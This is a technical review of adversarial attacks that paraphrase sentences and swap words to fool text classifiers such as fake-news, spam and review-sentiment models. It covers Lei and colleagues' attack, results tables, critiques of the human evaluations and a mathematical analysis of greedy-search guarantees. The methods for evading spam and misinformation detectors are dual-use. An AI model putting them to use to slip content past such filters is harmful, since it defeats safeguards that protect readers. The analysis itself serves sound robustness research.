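On Yelp reviews, the attack lowered an LSTM classifier's accuracy from 95.3% to 24.0%. Choosing replacements at random from the same candidates lowered it only to 94.5%, so nearly all of the drop came from how the attack chose replacements. Naive Bayes, the linear classifier in the tests, ended with the lowest accuracy on all three tasks, although the paper's abstract describes linear classifiers as less affected.

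Crowd workers then labelled 100 texts before and after the attack, with five judgements per text. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on the reviews and from 64% to 58% on news articles, and rose from 87% to 93% on email. The altered texts contained errors, often because a word has several senses. In one headline about a group claiming responsibility for a "shooting", that word became "filming".

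The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A 200-word text has up to 3,000 single-word replacements, and the attack tests all of them before it changes one word.

### The sentence stage

Lei and colleagues begin with the sentences:

1. Split the text into sentences and generate paraphrases of each with a pretrained model.
2. Keep at most 15 paraphrases per sentence, all with a Word Mover's similarity to the original of at least 0.75.
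3. Put each paraphrase into the text in turn, run the classifier, and keep the one that most raises the probability of the target class.
4. Repeat until that probability reaches 0.7 or the attack has used up its allowance of sentences, which is 20% for news and reviews and 60% for email.

The paraphrasing stage does not use the gradient because a paraphrase usually changes the number of words. Each gradient is computed for a particular position in the text, and after a paraphrase that position may hold a different word.

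One of the published examples shows the difficulty. A customer of a dog groomer wrote that the pricing was "also cheaper" than at some of the big chains. The paraphrase says that the price "is cheaper than some of the big names below". It drops "also", the fourth word of the sentence, so "cheaper" moves from fifth place to fourth. The gradient computed at the fourth position was for "also" and says nothing useful about "cheaper". (This one paraphrase moved the LSTM from 100% positive to 100% negative, although the rest of the review is full of praise.)

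By this argument, a gradient cannot predict the effect of a given paraphrase. An attacker could still add up the gradient norms in each sentence and paraphrase the highest-scoring sentences first. But there are fewer tests to save than in the word stage, because a text of ten sentences has at most 150 paraphrases to test per round, compared with 3,000 word replacements for a text of 200 words.

The printed pseudocode seems to contain a mistake. As written, it updates the text after each sentence rather than after comparing all of them, and it checks the 20% limit only once per pass, so it could reword every sentence before the limit took effect. The description above follows what Lei and colleagues appear to have intended.

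### The word stage

If the target probability is still below 0.7, the attack turns to single words:

1. For each word, collect up to 15 neighbours from an embedding space built for paraphrases. Discard any with a similarity below 0.75, and any that change the log-probability of the text under a language model by more than 2.
2. Compute the gradient of the target probability and select the five words with the largest gradient norms.
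3. Try combinations of replacements for these five words, with the option of leaving a word unchanged, and keep the text with the highest target probability.
4. Compute the gradient again and repeat, until the probability reaches 0.7 or the attack has replaced 20% of the words.

As with the older attack, email is exempt from the language-model limit. In the pseudocode, the limit applies only to word replacements, not to paraphrased sentences, possibly because paraphrasing can change a sentence's length. If the model gives a word a probability of one in a thousand, that word adds 6.9 to the negative log-probability, so a paraphrase that only dropped it could exceed a limit of 2.

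The pseudocode doesn't cover the case where none of the combinations helps. The unaltered text is among the candidates, so the attack would keep it, compute the same gradient, select the same five words and loop forever. A working program must have another stopping rule.

### How many texts a round tests

With 15 replacements for each of five words, and the option of keeping the original, the number of combinations is

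$$16^5 = 1{,}048{,}576 .$$

The pseudocode builds all of these texts, and the published paper also describes the candidate set as "all possible transformations" of the selected words. If so, a round on a 200-word text would take about 350 times as many classifier runs as a round of the older greedy search.

The reported timings rule this out. Slides by Lei and colleagues give the times in seconds, and the word stage took 0.05 seconds for Yelp reviews with a 20% limit. Even if the attack needed only one round, the classifier would have had to process about 21 million reviews a second.

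The slides describe the step differently, as a "greedy search over the replacements" for the selected words. According to *Student Lei's AI research paper featured in Nature* (2019), a news item from Lei's institute, the Oden Institute, the attack tries a few synonyms for the most important word, keeps the best one, and moves on to the next word. That would take at most 75 runs per round.

Small candidate sets would also explain the speed. If the filters left only three replacements for each of five words, there would be $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, counting the original word as a fourth option. The older search would need about 3,000 runs to change five words of a 200-word text with the same candidates, so testing every combination would take about a third as many runs.

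It matters whether the program chose the five replacements together or one at a time, because Lei and colleagues present the joint effect of several replacements as the advantage of changing five words at once. A search that fixes each replacement before trying the next takes earlier changes into account, but it misses pairs of replacements that help only when made together.

### Accuracy after both stages

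The experiments covered fake-news detection, spam filtering and Yelp reviews, with a convolutional classifier and an LSTM for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The third column of figures comes from Kuleshov and colleagues. The last column comes from a new run of their greedy search, using the same candidate words as the new attack.

| Task and classifier | Before | Sentences and words | Older greedy, as first reported | Older greedy, same candidates |
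|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, convolutional | 93.1 | 35.4 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| News, LSTM | 93.3 | 16.5 | 37.0 | 22.8 |
| Spam, convolutional | 99.1 | 48.6 | 64.5 | 63.5 |
| Spam, LSTM | 99.7 | 31.1 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| Yelp, convolutional | 93.6 | 23.1 | 39.0 | 41.2 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 96.4 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 29.2 |

The new attack did better in five of the six rows, although the older one could replace up to 50% of the words instead of 20%. The exception is the LSTM on Yelp reviews, where the older attack lowered accuracy more in both versions. With the same candidates, the two attacks were about level there, differing by only 0.8 points. The Oden Institute reports that the new attack lowered accuracy "even further" on all three tasks, but its own rounded figures for Yelp are 29% for the old attack and 30% for the new one.

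Much of the most striking result comes from the candidate words. On news with the LSTM, the new attack reduced accuracy to 20.5 points below the figure Kuleshov and colleagues had reported, but the gap was 6.3 points when the older search used the same candidates. TextAttack's documentation warns about comparisons like the first one, because a higher success rate can come from a better search, better replacements or looser constraints.

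The word limits are also hard to compare, because the 20% limit counts only replacements in the word stage, while a paraphrase can change most of a sentence. If the sentences are of similar length, rewording 20% of them and then replacing 20% of the words could alter up to about 40% of a news article. For email, where the attack may reword 60% of the sentences, the total could reach 80%, well above the older attack's 50%. The new attack therefore makes fewer single-word replacements but does not necessarily preserve more of the original text.

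Lei and colleagues conclude from these results that combining sentence and word paraphrasing is much more effective than only replacing words. The table alone is not enough to establish this, because the two attacks also search for word replacements differently.

### The word stage on its own

Another experiment skipped the sentence paraphrasing stage and compared three ways of choosing word replacements from the same candidates on the convolutional classifiers. The table shows the success rate when each attack could replace 20% of the words, and the time in seconds.

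| Task | Greedy search by output | Method attributed to Gong and colleagues | Gradient picks five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4% (1.46) | 12.8% (0.21) | 45.4% (0.31) |
| Spam | 24.9% (0.33) | 3.4% (0.05) | 45.3% (0.09) |
| Yelp | 45.0% (0.21) | 9.1% (0.03) | 55.9% (0.05) |

The gradient-guided search succeeded most often and took about a quarter as long as the greedy search. It also succeeded most often with a 5% limit, on 39.7% of the news articles compared with 26.2% for the greedy search.

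The middle column probably measures a different method from the one Gong and colleagues published. They shifted all the embeddings and rounded them to the nearest words in a vocabulary of 2.2 million. Lei and colleagues describe the method as choosing synonyms by the linear estimate, and for this comparison they gave it the same short candidate lists as the other two methods. The poor results in that column are therefore evidence against relying on a single linear estimate, but provide little evidence about rounding.

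In the preprint, Lei and colleagues point out a more serious problem with the comparison with greedy search. They ran the convolutional classifier with 5% dropout, which sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero. Developers normally use dropout only in training. With dropout left on, the same text gets a slightly different probability every time.

This noise hurts a search that changes one word at a time, because the effect of a single replacement may be smaller than the noise. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. Among 3,000 tested replacements, the largest overestimate will be about 3.5 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1, so a replacement that really raises the target probability by 0.02 is unlikely to rank first. Changing five words at once has a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from the noise.

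Part of the gradient-guided search's lead may therefore come from an unusual setting that put the competing method at a disadvantage. The difference might be smaller with an ordinary classifier, which has dropout switched off. An attacker facing a noisy classifier could average several runs for each replacement, though this would take more computation. The conference website's copy of *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* also gives dropout as a partial reason for the lead, but omits the 5% figure, which the slides repeat.

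The results for both stages partly fit this explanation. With the same candidates, the new attack beat the older one by 15 to 35 points on the convolutional classifiers, but by at most 6.5 points on the LSTMs. The preprint connects dropout only with the convolutional results.

But other evidence suggests that dropout was not the main cause. The older attack did about equally badly on convolutional classifiers in its first publication. Their accuracies under attack were 71.0%, 64.5% and 39.0% there, and 70.5%, 63.5% and 41.2% in the new run. If Kuleshov and colleagues switched dropout off, as is usual, the noise can't have made much difference.

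Another possible explanation is that the convolutional network keeps only the highest score for each filter. If two places in the text give a filter nearly the same high score, changing one of them barely lowers the maximum, so a search that tests single replacements finds little to gain. A search that tests changes to both places together can find a larger drop. This would help the gradient-guided search only if it tests combinations, which is unclear from the slides. Rerunning both searches with dropout off would distinguish the two explanations.

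### How much the sentence stage adds

Lei and colleagues also tested the LSTM classifiers while separately varying how many sentences the attack could paraphrase, from 0% to 60%, and how many words it could replace, from 0% to 30%. Paraphrasing sentences helped most when the attack could replace few words. On Yelp reviews, replacing up to 10% of the words succeeded on only about 5% of the texts. When the attack could first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences, it succeeded on almost 60% of the texts with the same word limit.

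That last figure is the success rate of both stages together, not of sentence paraphrasing alone. It also depends on allowing up to 60% of the sentences to be paraphrased, three times the limit for Yelp in the main experiment.

The two tables above allow a rough estimate of the attack's success rate against the convolutional classifiers at the allowances used in the main experiment. If the attack targets only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, the success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack. For news this is $(93.1 - 35.4)/93.1$, or about 62%.

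| Task | Words only | Sentences and words |
|---|---|---|
| News | 45.4% | about 62% |
| Spam | 45.3% | about 51% |
| Yelp | 55.9% | about 75% |

On this estimate, the sentence stage added 17 points on news and 19 on Yelp, but only 6 on spam, where the attack could reword three times as many sentences.

A gain of 6 points may be within the error of the method. The same calculation for the older greedy search on news gives a success rate of about 24% when it could replace half the words, lower than the 28.4% reported for a limit of 20%. Raising the limit should not make an attack less successful, so the two experiments probably used different samples, counted success differently, or were affected by noise from dropout.

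Some of the sentence stage's strength comes from small edits rather than rewording. Lei and colleagues note that adding or removing a space sometimes changed the output greatly. In one article, the paraphrase model turned "that's" into "that 's", which a classifier may read as different tokens. The Oden Institute also mentions changes from "it is" to "it's" and from "those" to "these". Such edits are harmless to a reader, and a classifier's owner could remove many of them by standardising spaces and contractions before classification.

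Which words an attack may replace also matters. TextAttack's version of the older greedy attack never replaces stop words, so it could not change "those" to "these".

### Whether readers accept the texts

Lei and colleagues write that sentence paraphrases preserve the original meaning almost perfectly, but their own examples are less convincing. In a news report on bombings in Brussels, five men who "played a part" in the attacks became five people who "took a shot" in them. In an email about the programming language R, "Please consult John M. Chambers", the start of a book reference, became "Contact John M. Chambers", which seems to mean getting in touch with the author instead of reading the book.

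A reader would probably still assign the right label to both texts, which is all the definition of an adversarial example requires. To test this, five people labelled 60 texts, half original and half altered, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a person had written each one. The majority vote decided each text's label.

| | News | Spam | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, original | 70% | 80% | 100% |
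| Correct labels, altered | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Human-written rating, original | 3.06 | 3.23 | 1.93 |
| Human-written rating, altered | 3.13 | 3.10 | 2.10 |

Lei and colleagues take these results to show that the altered texts are coherent and faithful to the originals, but the test is too small to show much. All six accuracies are multiples of 10%, which fits ten texts for each figure, or 60 in all. If so, the drop from 70% to 50% on news is a difference of two articles. Even if readers were equally good at labelling original and altered articles, and got 12 of the 20 right, a gap of two or more would occur about 65% of the time.

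The perfect score on Yelp is also limited evidence, because it covers only ten reviews. If readers could correctly label only 74% of all altered reviews, they would still get ten out of ten about once in 20 tests. It is therefore unlikely that most altered reviews mislead readers, but a sizeable minority might.

Readers labelled half of the altered news articles correctly, no better than guessing between real and fake. They also found the original articles hard to label. Fake-news detection is a poor task for this kind of test because many readers cannot tell the right label from the text alone. The older attack's test had the same weakness, with readers labelling 64% of unaltered news articles correctly.

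The ratings are also weak evidence that the altered texts seem human-written. Readers gave genuine Yelp reviews an average of only 1.93, which means they thought a machine had probably written them, and the altered reviews scored slightly higher. Lei and colleagues add that this difference may not be statistically significant.

The evaluators were asked only to label each text and judge who had written it, not whether its meaning had survived. Lingfei Wu, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview for TechTalks' *If AI can read, then plain text can be weaponized* (2019) that the evaluators found it very hard to see a difference in meaning, but the published test doesn't measure this. In the attack's favour, Stephen Merity, a researcher not involved in the work, said in the same article that evaluators who know a machine may have altered a text look for flaws, while ordinary readers put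 odd sentences down to careless writers.

Lei and colleagues also used a language model to compare the fluency of the original and altered texts. For each run of three words, they took the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned, so lower values mean more predictable text. The average for the news articles was 11.1 before the attack on the LSTM and 10.9 after it. For Yelp reviews, it fell from 11.0 to 10.3.

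For news and reviews, the similar values partly result from the method itself, because its word stage rejects replacements that change the text's probability too much. Short runs of words are also weak evidence that a sentence makes sense, since a common phrase like "took a shot" can appear in a sentence that doesn't.

### Later attacks that rewrite sentences

Later work has mostly replaced the search through ready-made paraphrases with models that generate the altered text. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained a model to produce adversarial versions of reviews. Once trained, it generated them in about a tenth of the time that leading attacks needed, and human judges found that the texts kept their original sentiment. Most of the computation happens during training, so the method makes sense for altering thousands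 of reviews but not for altering a single text.

Large language models have made good paraphrases much easier to obtain. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses them to combine sentence and word changes more closely. The attack prompts a language model to rephrase a text, for example by simplifying it or changing its style. It then breaks the changes into small edits and applies them using beam search until the classifier assigns a different label.

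This removes a weakness of the two-stage attack, which must accept or reject each paraphrase as a whole. In the groomer's review, for instance, the classifier may have reacted only to "below", but the attack also changed "pricing" and dropped "also". With separate edits, the attacker can keep the ones that affect the classifier and leave the rest of the sentence alone. The method did particularly well on long news articles when the attacker had a limited number of queries.

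*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models for the whole process, without a synonym list or gradient-based ranking. It attacks language models used as classifiers, and its texts also fooled models that the attacker had not used to write them.

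## When greedy search is guaranteed to do well

Greedy search can miss changes that help only in combination. Lei and colleagues tried to prove that this weakens attacks on some text classifiers only slightly. Their theorem about recurrent networks holds, but their theorem about convolutional networks is false as stated, although a weaker version is true. Both theorems assume classifiers far simpler than the ones Lei and colleagues attacked, and neither covers a search that uses the gradient to decide which words to try.

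### The attack as a choice of words

Suppose the attacker may change at most $m$ words of a text $x$. For any set $S$ of word positions, let $f(S)$ be the best target score the attacker can reach by changing only words in $S$:

$$f(S) = \max_{\mathrm{supp}(l) \subseteq S} C_y(T_l(x)) .$$

The list $l$ gives the replacement for each word, with 0 for an unchanged word, and $\mathrm{supp}(l)$ is the set of positions that change. $T_l(x)$ is the altered text, and $C_y$ is the classifier's score for the target label $y$. If $S$ contains two words with two candidates each, $f(S)$ is the highest of nine scores. The attacker wants the set of at most $m$ words with the highest $f(S)$.

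Adding a word to $S$ never lowers $f(S)$, because the attacker can leave that word unchanged. Functions with this property are called monotone. A function of the replacements actually made need not be monotone. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) gives an example in which replacing "arguably" with "probably" in "arguably the year's silliest movie" lowered the attack's score from 0.0041 to 0.0020.

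The drawback of $f$ is that computing it exactly means running the classifier on every combination of replacements for the words in $S$.

### Why the problem is hard, and when it is easy

The proof that the problem is NP-hard uses subset sum, a standard hard problem. Given whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a target $t$, it asks whether some of the numbers add up to exactly $t$. To turn this into an attack, give each word one replacement, let $z_i$ be 1 if the attacker replaces word $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let the classifier's score be

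$$-\Big(\sum_i a_i z_i - t\Big)^2 .$$

The score reaches zero only if the chosen numbers add up to $t$. An algorithm that always found the best attack would therefore solve subset sum.

Lei and colleagues add that the problem is hard even for some convex classifiers. The score above is concave, but adding $\lambda \sum_i (z_i^2 - z_i)$ with a large enough $\lambda$ makes it convex. The added term is zero when every $z_i$ is 0 or 1, so the score of every actual text stays the same. The preprint of *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* correctly states the reduction from subset sum to the attack. The copy on the conference website states it backwards, which would show only that the attack is no harder than subset sum.

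Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case over all classifiers, and some classifiers are easy to attack. If the attacker replaces the classifier with its linear estimate, then

$$f(S) \approx C_y(x) + \sum_{i \in S} w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the largest predicted gain among the candidates for word $i$, or zero if none is positive. Each word contributes separately, so greedy search finds the optimum.

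### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Submodular functions are less restricted than this linear sum but still suit greedy search. A function $f$ is submodular if, for any sets $A \subseteq B$ and any word $i$ outside $B$,

$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B) .$$

In other words, a word adds at least as much to a smaller set as to a larger set that contains the smaller one. In the linear case, it adds the same amount to both.

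In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that if $f$ is monotone and submodular, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. The argument is short. Let $S^*$ be the best set of $m$ words and $S_t$ the greedy set after $t$ steps. Adding all of $S^*$ to $S_t$ would close the gap $f(S^*) - f(S_t)$. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding those words separately must sum to at least this gap, so at least one of them closes $1/m$ of it. Greedy search picks a word that is at least as good. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/m$ of the gap, and after $m$ steps the remaining share is at most

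$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m < \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37 .$$

For small budgets the guarantee is slightly better, at 75% for two changes and 67% for five.

The guarantee applies to the target score, so greedy search can meet it without changing the label. Suppose the score starts at 0, the label flips at 10, and the best attack reaches 14. Greedy search is then guaranteed to reach only about 8.8, so it may fail on a text where a better search could succeed.

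### The theorem about convolutional classifiers

The convolutional classifier that Lei and colleagues analyse has the output $\sum_j u_j \hat c_j$ plus a constant, where $\hat c_j$ is again the highest score of filter $j$. Their theorem says that $f$ is submodular under these conditions:

- The network has no dropout and no softmax layer, so its output is a raw score.
- The windows do not overlap.
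- The output weights $u_j$ are all non-negative.
- The attacker considers only changes that raise the score.

The idea behind the proof is sound. A replacement increases a filter's maximum only by the amount its own score exceeds the current maximum. As the attacker changes more words, that maximum rises, so a given replacement adds less. A sum of these maxima with non-negative weights also has diminishing returns.

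This reasoning fails when a word has several candidates. Suppose three filters have output weights 5, 5 and 9, their activations all start at zero, and three words are in separate windows. One candidate for word 1 activates the first two filters, raising each from 0 to 1, and another activates the third filter. Word 2's only candidate activates the first filter, and word 3's only candidate activates the second.

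| Words the attacker may change | Best use of word 1 | $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First two filters | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| 1 and 2 | Third filter | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| 1 and 3 | Third filter | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Third filter | 9 + 5 + 5 = 19 |

Adding word 3 increases $f$ by 4 when the set contains only word 1, but by 5 when the set also contains word 2. Because the gain is larger for the larger set, $f$ is not submodular. The example meets every condition of the theorem and needs only one-word windows, three-dimensional embeddings and filters that each depend on one coordinate.

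The proof wrongly treats a difference of two maxima as a maximum of differences. The gain from word 3 is $f(\{1,3\}) - f(\{1\}) = 14 - 10 = 4$, and the best candidate for word 1 differs between the two terms. If word 1 has to keep the same candidate in both, word 3 gains 0 with the candidate for the first two filters and 5 with the candidate for the third. The larger gain, 5, would satisfy the inequality, but the true gain of 4 does not.

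With one replacement per word, the problem disappears. Let $b_j$ be the highest score that filter $j$ gives any window of the original text, and $r_{ij}$ its score for the window of word $i$ after the replacement. If no replacement lowers any filter's score, then

$$\hat c_j(S) = \max\Big(b_j,\ \max_{i \in S} r_{ij}\Big),$$

and adding word $i$ raises this by $\max(0,\ r_{ij} - \hat c_j(S))$, which can only shrink as $S$ grows.

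This repaired version also requires each window to contain at most one word that the attacker can change. Suppose a filter's best window scores 1.9, and another window, which scores 1.0, contains two words whose replacements add 0.8 each. Changing either word alone raises the second window's score to 1.8, so the maximum stays at 1.9. Changing both raises the score to 2.6, which increases the maximum by 0.7. This can happen even when the windows don't overlap. An attacker could restore the guarantee by treating each window as a single unit with one replacement phrase.

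Lei and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. Their published abstract says the function is submodular for "some popular neural network text classifiers" and does not mention the conditions.

### Half of the optimum with several candidates

When words have several candidate replacements, an attacker can still get a guarantee by searching over pairs of a word and one replacement. The score of a set of pairs is the weighted sum of the filters' maxima over those pairs. If each window contains at most one changeable word, this score is monotone and submodular, because each pair fixes its replacement. But this search adds a second limit, because the attacker can choose at most one pair per word.

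Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey showed in 1978 that greedy search achieves at least half of the best possible gain under limits of this kind. The three-filter example comes close to that minimum. Greedy search first uses word 1 to activate the first two filters, for a score of 10. Words 2 and 3 then add nothing, so it ends with 10 out of a possible 19, or 53%. If the third filter's weight were 9.99, the share would be 50.03%.

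This is also closer to how practical attacks work. The older greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues picks one replacement at a time, whereas a greedy search on $f$ itself would have to reconsider all its earlier replacements whenever it added a word.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, also treat an attack as a choice of pairs. They cite the 63% guarantee for greedy search, but that guarantee applies when the only limit is on the number of changes. In the example above, greedy search falls short of 63%.

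Their own method is a local search. At each step it adds a replacement, undoes one, or exchanges one for another, choosing the single move that raises the score most. They prove that it achieves at least half the optimum if the score is submodular and some word has more than two candidates. However, the proof gives a score of zero to any set with two replacements for the same word, which conflicts with submodularity. If a word has three candidates, adding a second one drops the score to zero and adding the third then changes nothing, so the loss from an extra candidate shrinks as the set grows. The result does hold for the pair function described above, which gives such sets an ordinary score. Local search does not help in the three-filter example, where no single move improves on 10.

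Liu and colleagues also give a bound for functions that are not submodular. It subtracts a penalty equal to the most that any two changes can gain together beyond their separate gains, multiplied by a count of pairs. For a text with 2,000 possible replacements and 20 changes, that count is over 39,000. Even if the extra gain is never more than 0.0001, the penalty may be almost 4. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing.

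### The theorem about recurrent classifiers

The second theorem covers a recurrent network whose state is a single number. At word $t$ the state becomes

$$h_t = \phi(w\, h_{t-1} + a_t),$$

where $a_t$ depends only on the word, and the output is a multiple of the final state. The text can have any length. The theorem requires $w$ and the output weight to be positive, and the activation function $\phi$ to be non-decreasing and concave, so that it never gets steeper as its input grows.

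Under these conditions, a larger $a_t$ never lowers the final score, so the best candidate for each word is the one with the largest $a_t$, whatever the attacker does to the other words. This argument avoids the error in the convolutional proof and allows any number of candidates per word.

The rest follows by induction. Suppose $h_{t-1}$ has diminishing returns. Multiplying it by a positive $w$ preserves this property, and so does adding a fixed amount when the attacker changes word $t$. Applying $\phi$ preserves it too, because a concave function rises less from a higher starting point. The final state therefore has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee applies.

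The conditions exclude most networks used in practice. A ReLU is not concave, because it is flat below zero and rises above it. If its input is $-1$ and two replacements each add 0.8, either one alone leaves the output at zero, but both together raise it to 0.6. The hyperbolic tangent, another common activation, is concave only for inputs of zero or more. A network that meets the conditions also cannot learn that "not" reverses the effect of "bad", because "bad" pushes the state in the same direction regardless of the words before it.

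### Increasing returns in real classifiers

The convolutional theorem requires non-negative output weights, so it covers adding evidence for a new label but not removing evidence for the current one. An attacker usually has to do both. Filters that detect the current label have negative weights in the target label's score, and the attacker needs to lower their maxima. If two phrases give such a filter the same high score, changing only one leaves the maximum unchanged. Removing evidence therefore often has increasing returns, whereas adding it tends to have diminishing returns.

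The softmax layer also produces increasing returns. Suppose the log-odds of the target label start at $-3$ and every replacement adds exactly 1. The probability then rises from 4.7% to 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%, so each replacement adds more than the last. With two classes this doesn't harm greedy search, because the change that most raises the log-odds also most raises the probability. But a function of probabilities may not be submodular even if the underlying score is additive.

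Liu and colleagues tested whether the attack objective was submodular for 100 texts from each of three datasets, using a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. It was submodular for only one of the 300 texts, and they conclude that the objective of a word-level attack is almost never submodular. The usual objective is a probability, so the softmax layer could account for many of the failures. They also tested functions of word-replacement pairs rather than $f$.

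One of their examples shows an effect that softmax alone cannot explain. A BERT classifier gave a positive film review a 0.00002432 probability of being negative. Replacing one word with "get" multiplied this probability by 1.12. When the attacker had first replaced another word with "cinema", the same change multiplied it by 1.18. If the two changes had acted independently on the log-odds, the factors would have been almost equal.

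Greedy search can still perform well without a guarantee, but other methods may do better. When Liu and colleagues replaced TextFooler's search with their local search and kept its candidates, the success rate against BERT on short film reviews rose from 78.59% to 92.94%, and the average number of queries rose from 128 to 614. They also tested a greedy search over all the pairs, which had consistently lower success rates than local search.

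### Weak submodularity

A function with slightly increasing returns can still have a useful guarantee. The submodularity ratio compares the gains from adding the members of a set $A$ separately with the gain from adding them all at once:

$$\gamma = \min_{S, A} \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \big[f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S)\big]}{f(S \cup A) - f(S)} .$$

Submodular functions have a ratio of 1, and functions with a positive ratio below 1 are called weakly submodular. For a weakly submodular function with ratio $\gamma$, greedy search achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the optimum, which is 39% for a ratio of 0.5 and 10% for a ratio of 0.1.

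In the three-filter example, words 2 and 3 each add 4 to the set containing word 1, but together they add 9. The ratio is $8/9$, so greedy search on $f$ is guaranteed to reach at least 59% of the optimum. If only the third filter's weight changes, from 9 to 5, words 2 and 3 separately add nothing to word 1 but together add 5, so the ratio is zero and there is no guarantee.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, applied this idea to attacks on classifiers. They accept the theorems of Lei and colleagues but object that positive weights restrict the choice of classifier and can reduce its accuracy. They use curvature limits instead. For any two permitted inputs $p$ and $q$, the error of the linear estimate must satisfy

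$$-\frac{M}{2}\lVert q-p\rVert^2 \;\le\; f_y(q) - f_y(p) - \nabla f_y(p)\cdot(q-p) \;\le\; -\frac{c}{2}\lVert q-p\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's score for the target label. A positive $c$ makes the score strongly concave, and a negative $c$ lets it curve upwards. A draft of *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* states that for positive $c$ the submodularity ratio is at least $c/M$, with a more complicated formula for other cases.

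That result cannot hold in general for changes that the attacker must make in full or not at all. Take two possible changes, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal to 1 if the attacker makes them, and the score

$$-(z_1 - z_2)^2 + 0.5(z_1 + z_2) - 0.05(z_1^2 + z_2^2) .$$

The score is strongly concave, with $c = 0.1$ and $M = 4.1$, so the ratio should be at least 0.024. But either change alone lowers the score from 0 to $-0.55$, so an attacker who can make only one would leave the text unchanged and gain zero. Making both changes raises the score to 0.9, so the ratio of the separate gains to the joint gain is zero.

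The likely cause is that the draft builds on work by Elenberg and colleagues (2018) about selecting features for a statistical model. In that setting, each selected feature can take any value, so a small step along the gradient always gains something, but an attacker who replaces a word has to take the whole step.

A high ratio means only that greedy search comes close to the best available attack. If the best attack barely changes the score, a greedy attack will fail even if it achieves most of that change.

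### Why a gradient shortlist has no such guarantee

All these guarantees assume that greedy search measures the true gain of every available change. The attack by Lei and colleagues measures changes only for the five words with the largest gradient norms, and the best word to change may not be among them.

If the filters in the three-filter example use ReLU units whose inputs start slightly below zero, all three outputs are still zero, but so are all the gradients. Choosing five words by gradient is then arbitrary, and in a long text it may miss all three words that matter. A greedy search by true gain would find them immediately.

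A shortlist would preserve part of the guarantee if it always contained a word with at least a fixed share $\alpha$ of the best available gain. By the same argument as before, the attack would achieve at least $1 - e^{-\alpha}$ of the optimum when $f$ is submodular. To establish that the shortlist always contains such a word, an attacker would need to know that words with large gradients have large gains.

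Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, prove a result in the other direction, which limits how large a gain can be. They represent each possible value of a feature, such as a word at some position, by an indicator that is 1 if the input has that value and 0 otherwise. The gradient in their theorem is taken with respect to these indicators, as in HotFlip, and not with respect to the embeddings. If $b$ and $b'$ are two versions of an input that differ in the indicators $\nu$, then

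$$\lvert f_y(b') - f_y(b)\rvert \le \max\left\{ \frac{\lVert \nabla f_y(b)_\nu \rVert^2}{2c},\ \lVert \nabla f_y(b)_\nu \rVert + \frac{M\zeta}{2} \right\}.$$

The two versions may differ from the original input, and from each other, in at most $\zeta$ indicators. The classifier must be differentiable, and the size of the linear estimate's error must lie between $c/2$ and $M/2$ times the squared distance between the inputs. The proof adds this error to the linear estimate. The two expressions cover the cases where the score curves downwards and upwards. A word substitution changes two indicators, so the gradient term in the second expression should strictly include a factor of $\sqrt 2$, but a constant factor does not affect a ranking.

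The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gain from each substitution, although Bao and colleagues take it as support for ranking features by gradient. Suppose the second expression is the larger one and $M$ is 0.2. Substitutions with gradient norms of 0.3 and 0.1 then have limits of 0.5 and 0.3, but their actual gains could be 0 and 0.3, which would reverse the ranking. Even a substitution with a gradient of zero has a limit of 0.2.

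They also claim that attacks on such classifiers are weakly submodular. For scores that curve downwards, their proof requires the curvature to be small compared with the gradient, which is not the case in the two-change example above. The networks in their experiments use ReLU units, which are not differentiable at zero.

### How FEAT performed

FEAT, the attack by Bao and colleagues, uses the gradient to shortlist features and then chooses among them with a bandit algorithm, which learns the value of each option by trying it. FEAT repeatedly picks the feature with the highest optimistic estimate, which combines its average gain so far with an allowance for uncertainty. After several rounds, it computes the gradient again and makes a new shortlist.

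A second theorem bounds the expected loss from picking inferior features. This loss is measured only against the best feature on the shortlist, so the bound does not account for useful features that the gradient missed. The theorem also assumes that each feature's gain stays stable, although each change to the text can alter the gains of the others. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this and rely on measurements over a few consecutive rounds.

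They tested the attack on Yelp reviews with one to five stars, reports of network attacks, malware, and health records used to predict heart failure. The table gives the success rate as a percentage, with the average number of queries in brackets. The attacks could change up to 6 words of a review, 5 entries of a network report, 14 malware features or 6 entries of a health record.

| Search | Reviews | Network attacks | Malware | Health records |
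|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, all features | 97 (24,000) | 80 (37,000) | 88 (213,256) | 84 (58,000) |
| Greedy, gradient shortlist | 96 (7,000) | 77 (127) | 80 (27,758) | 94 (35) |
| Lei and colleagues' attack | 78 (10,000) | 59 (2,100) | 67 (18,563) | 94 (204) |
| Bandit, random shortlist | 90 (2,057) | 74 (2,500) | 87 (9,959) | 94 (7,108) |
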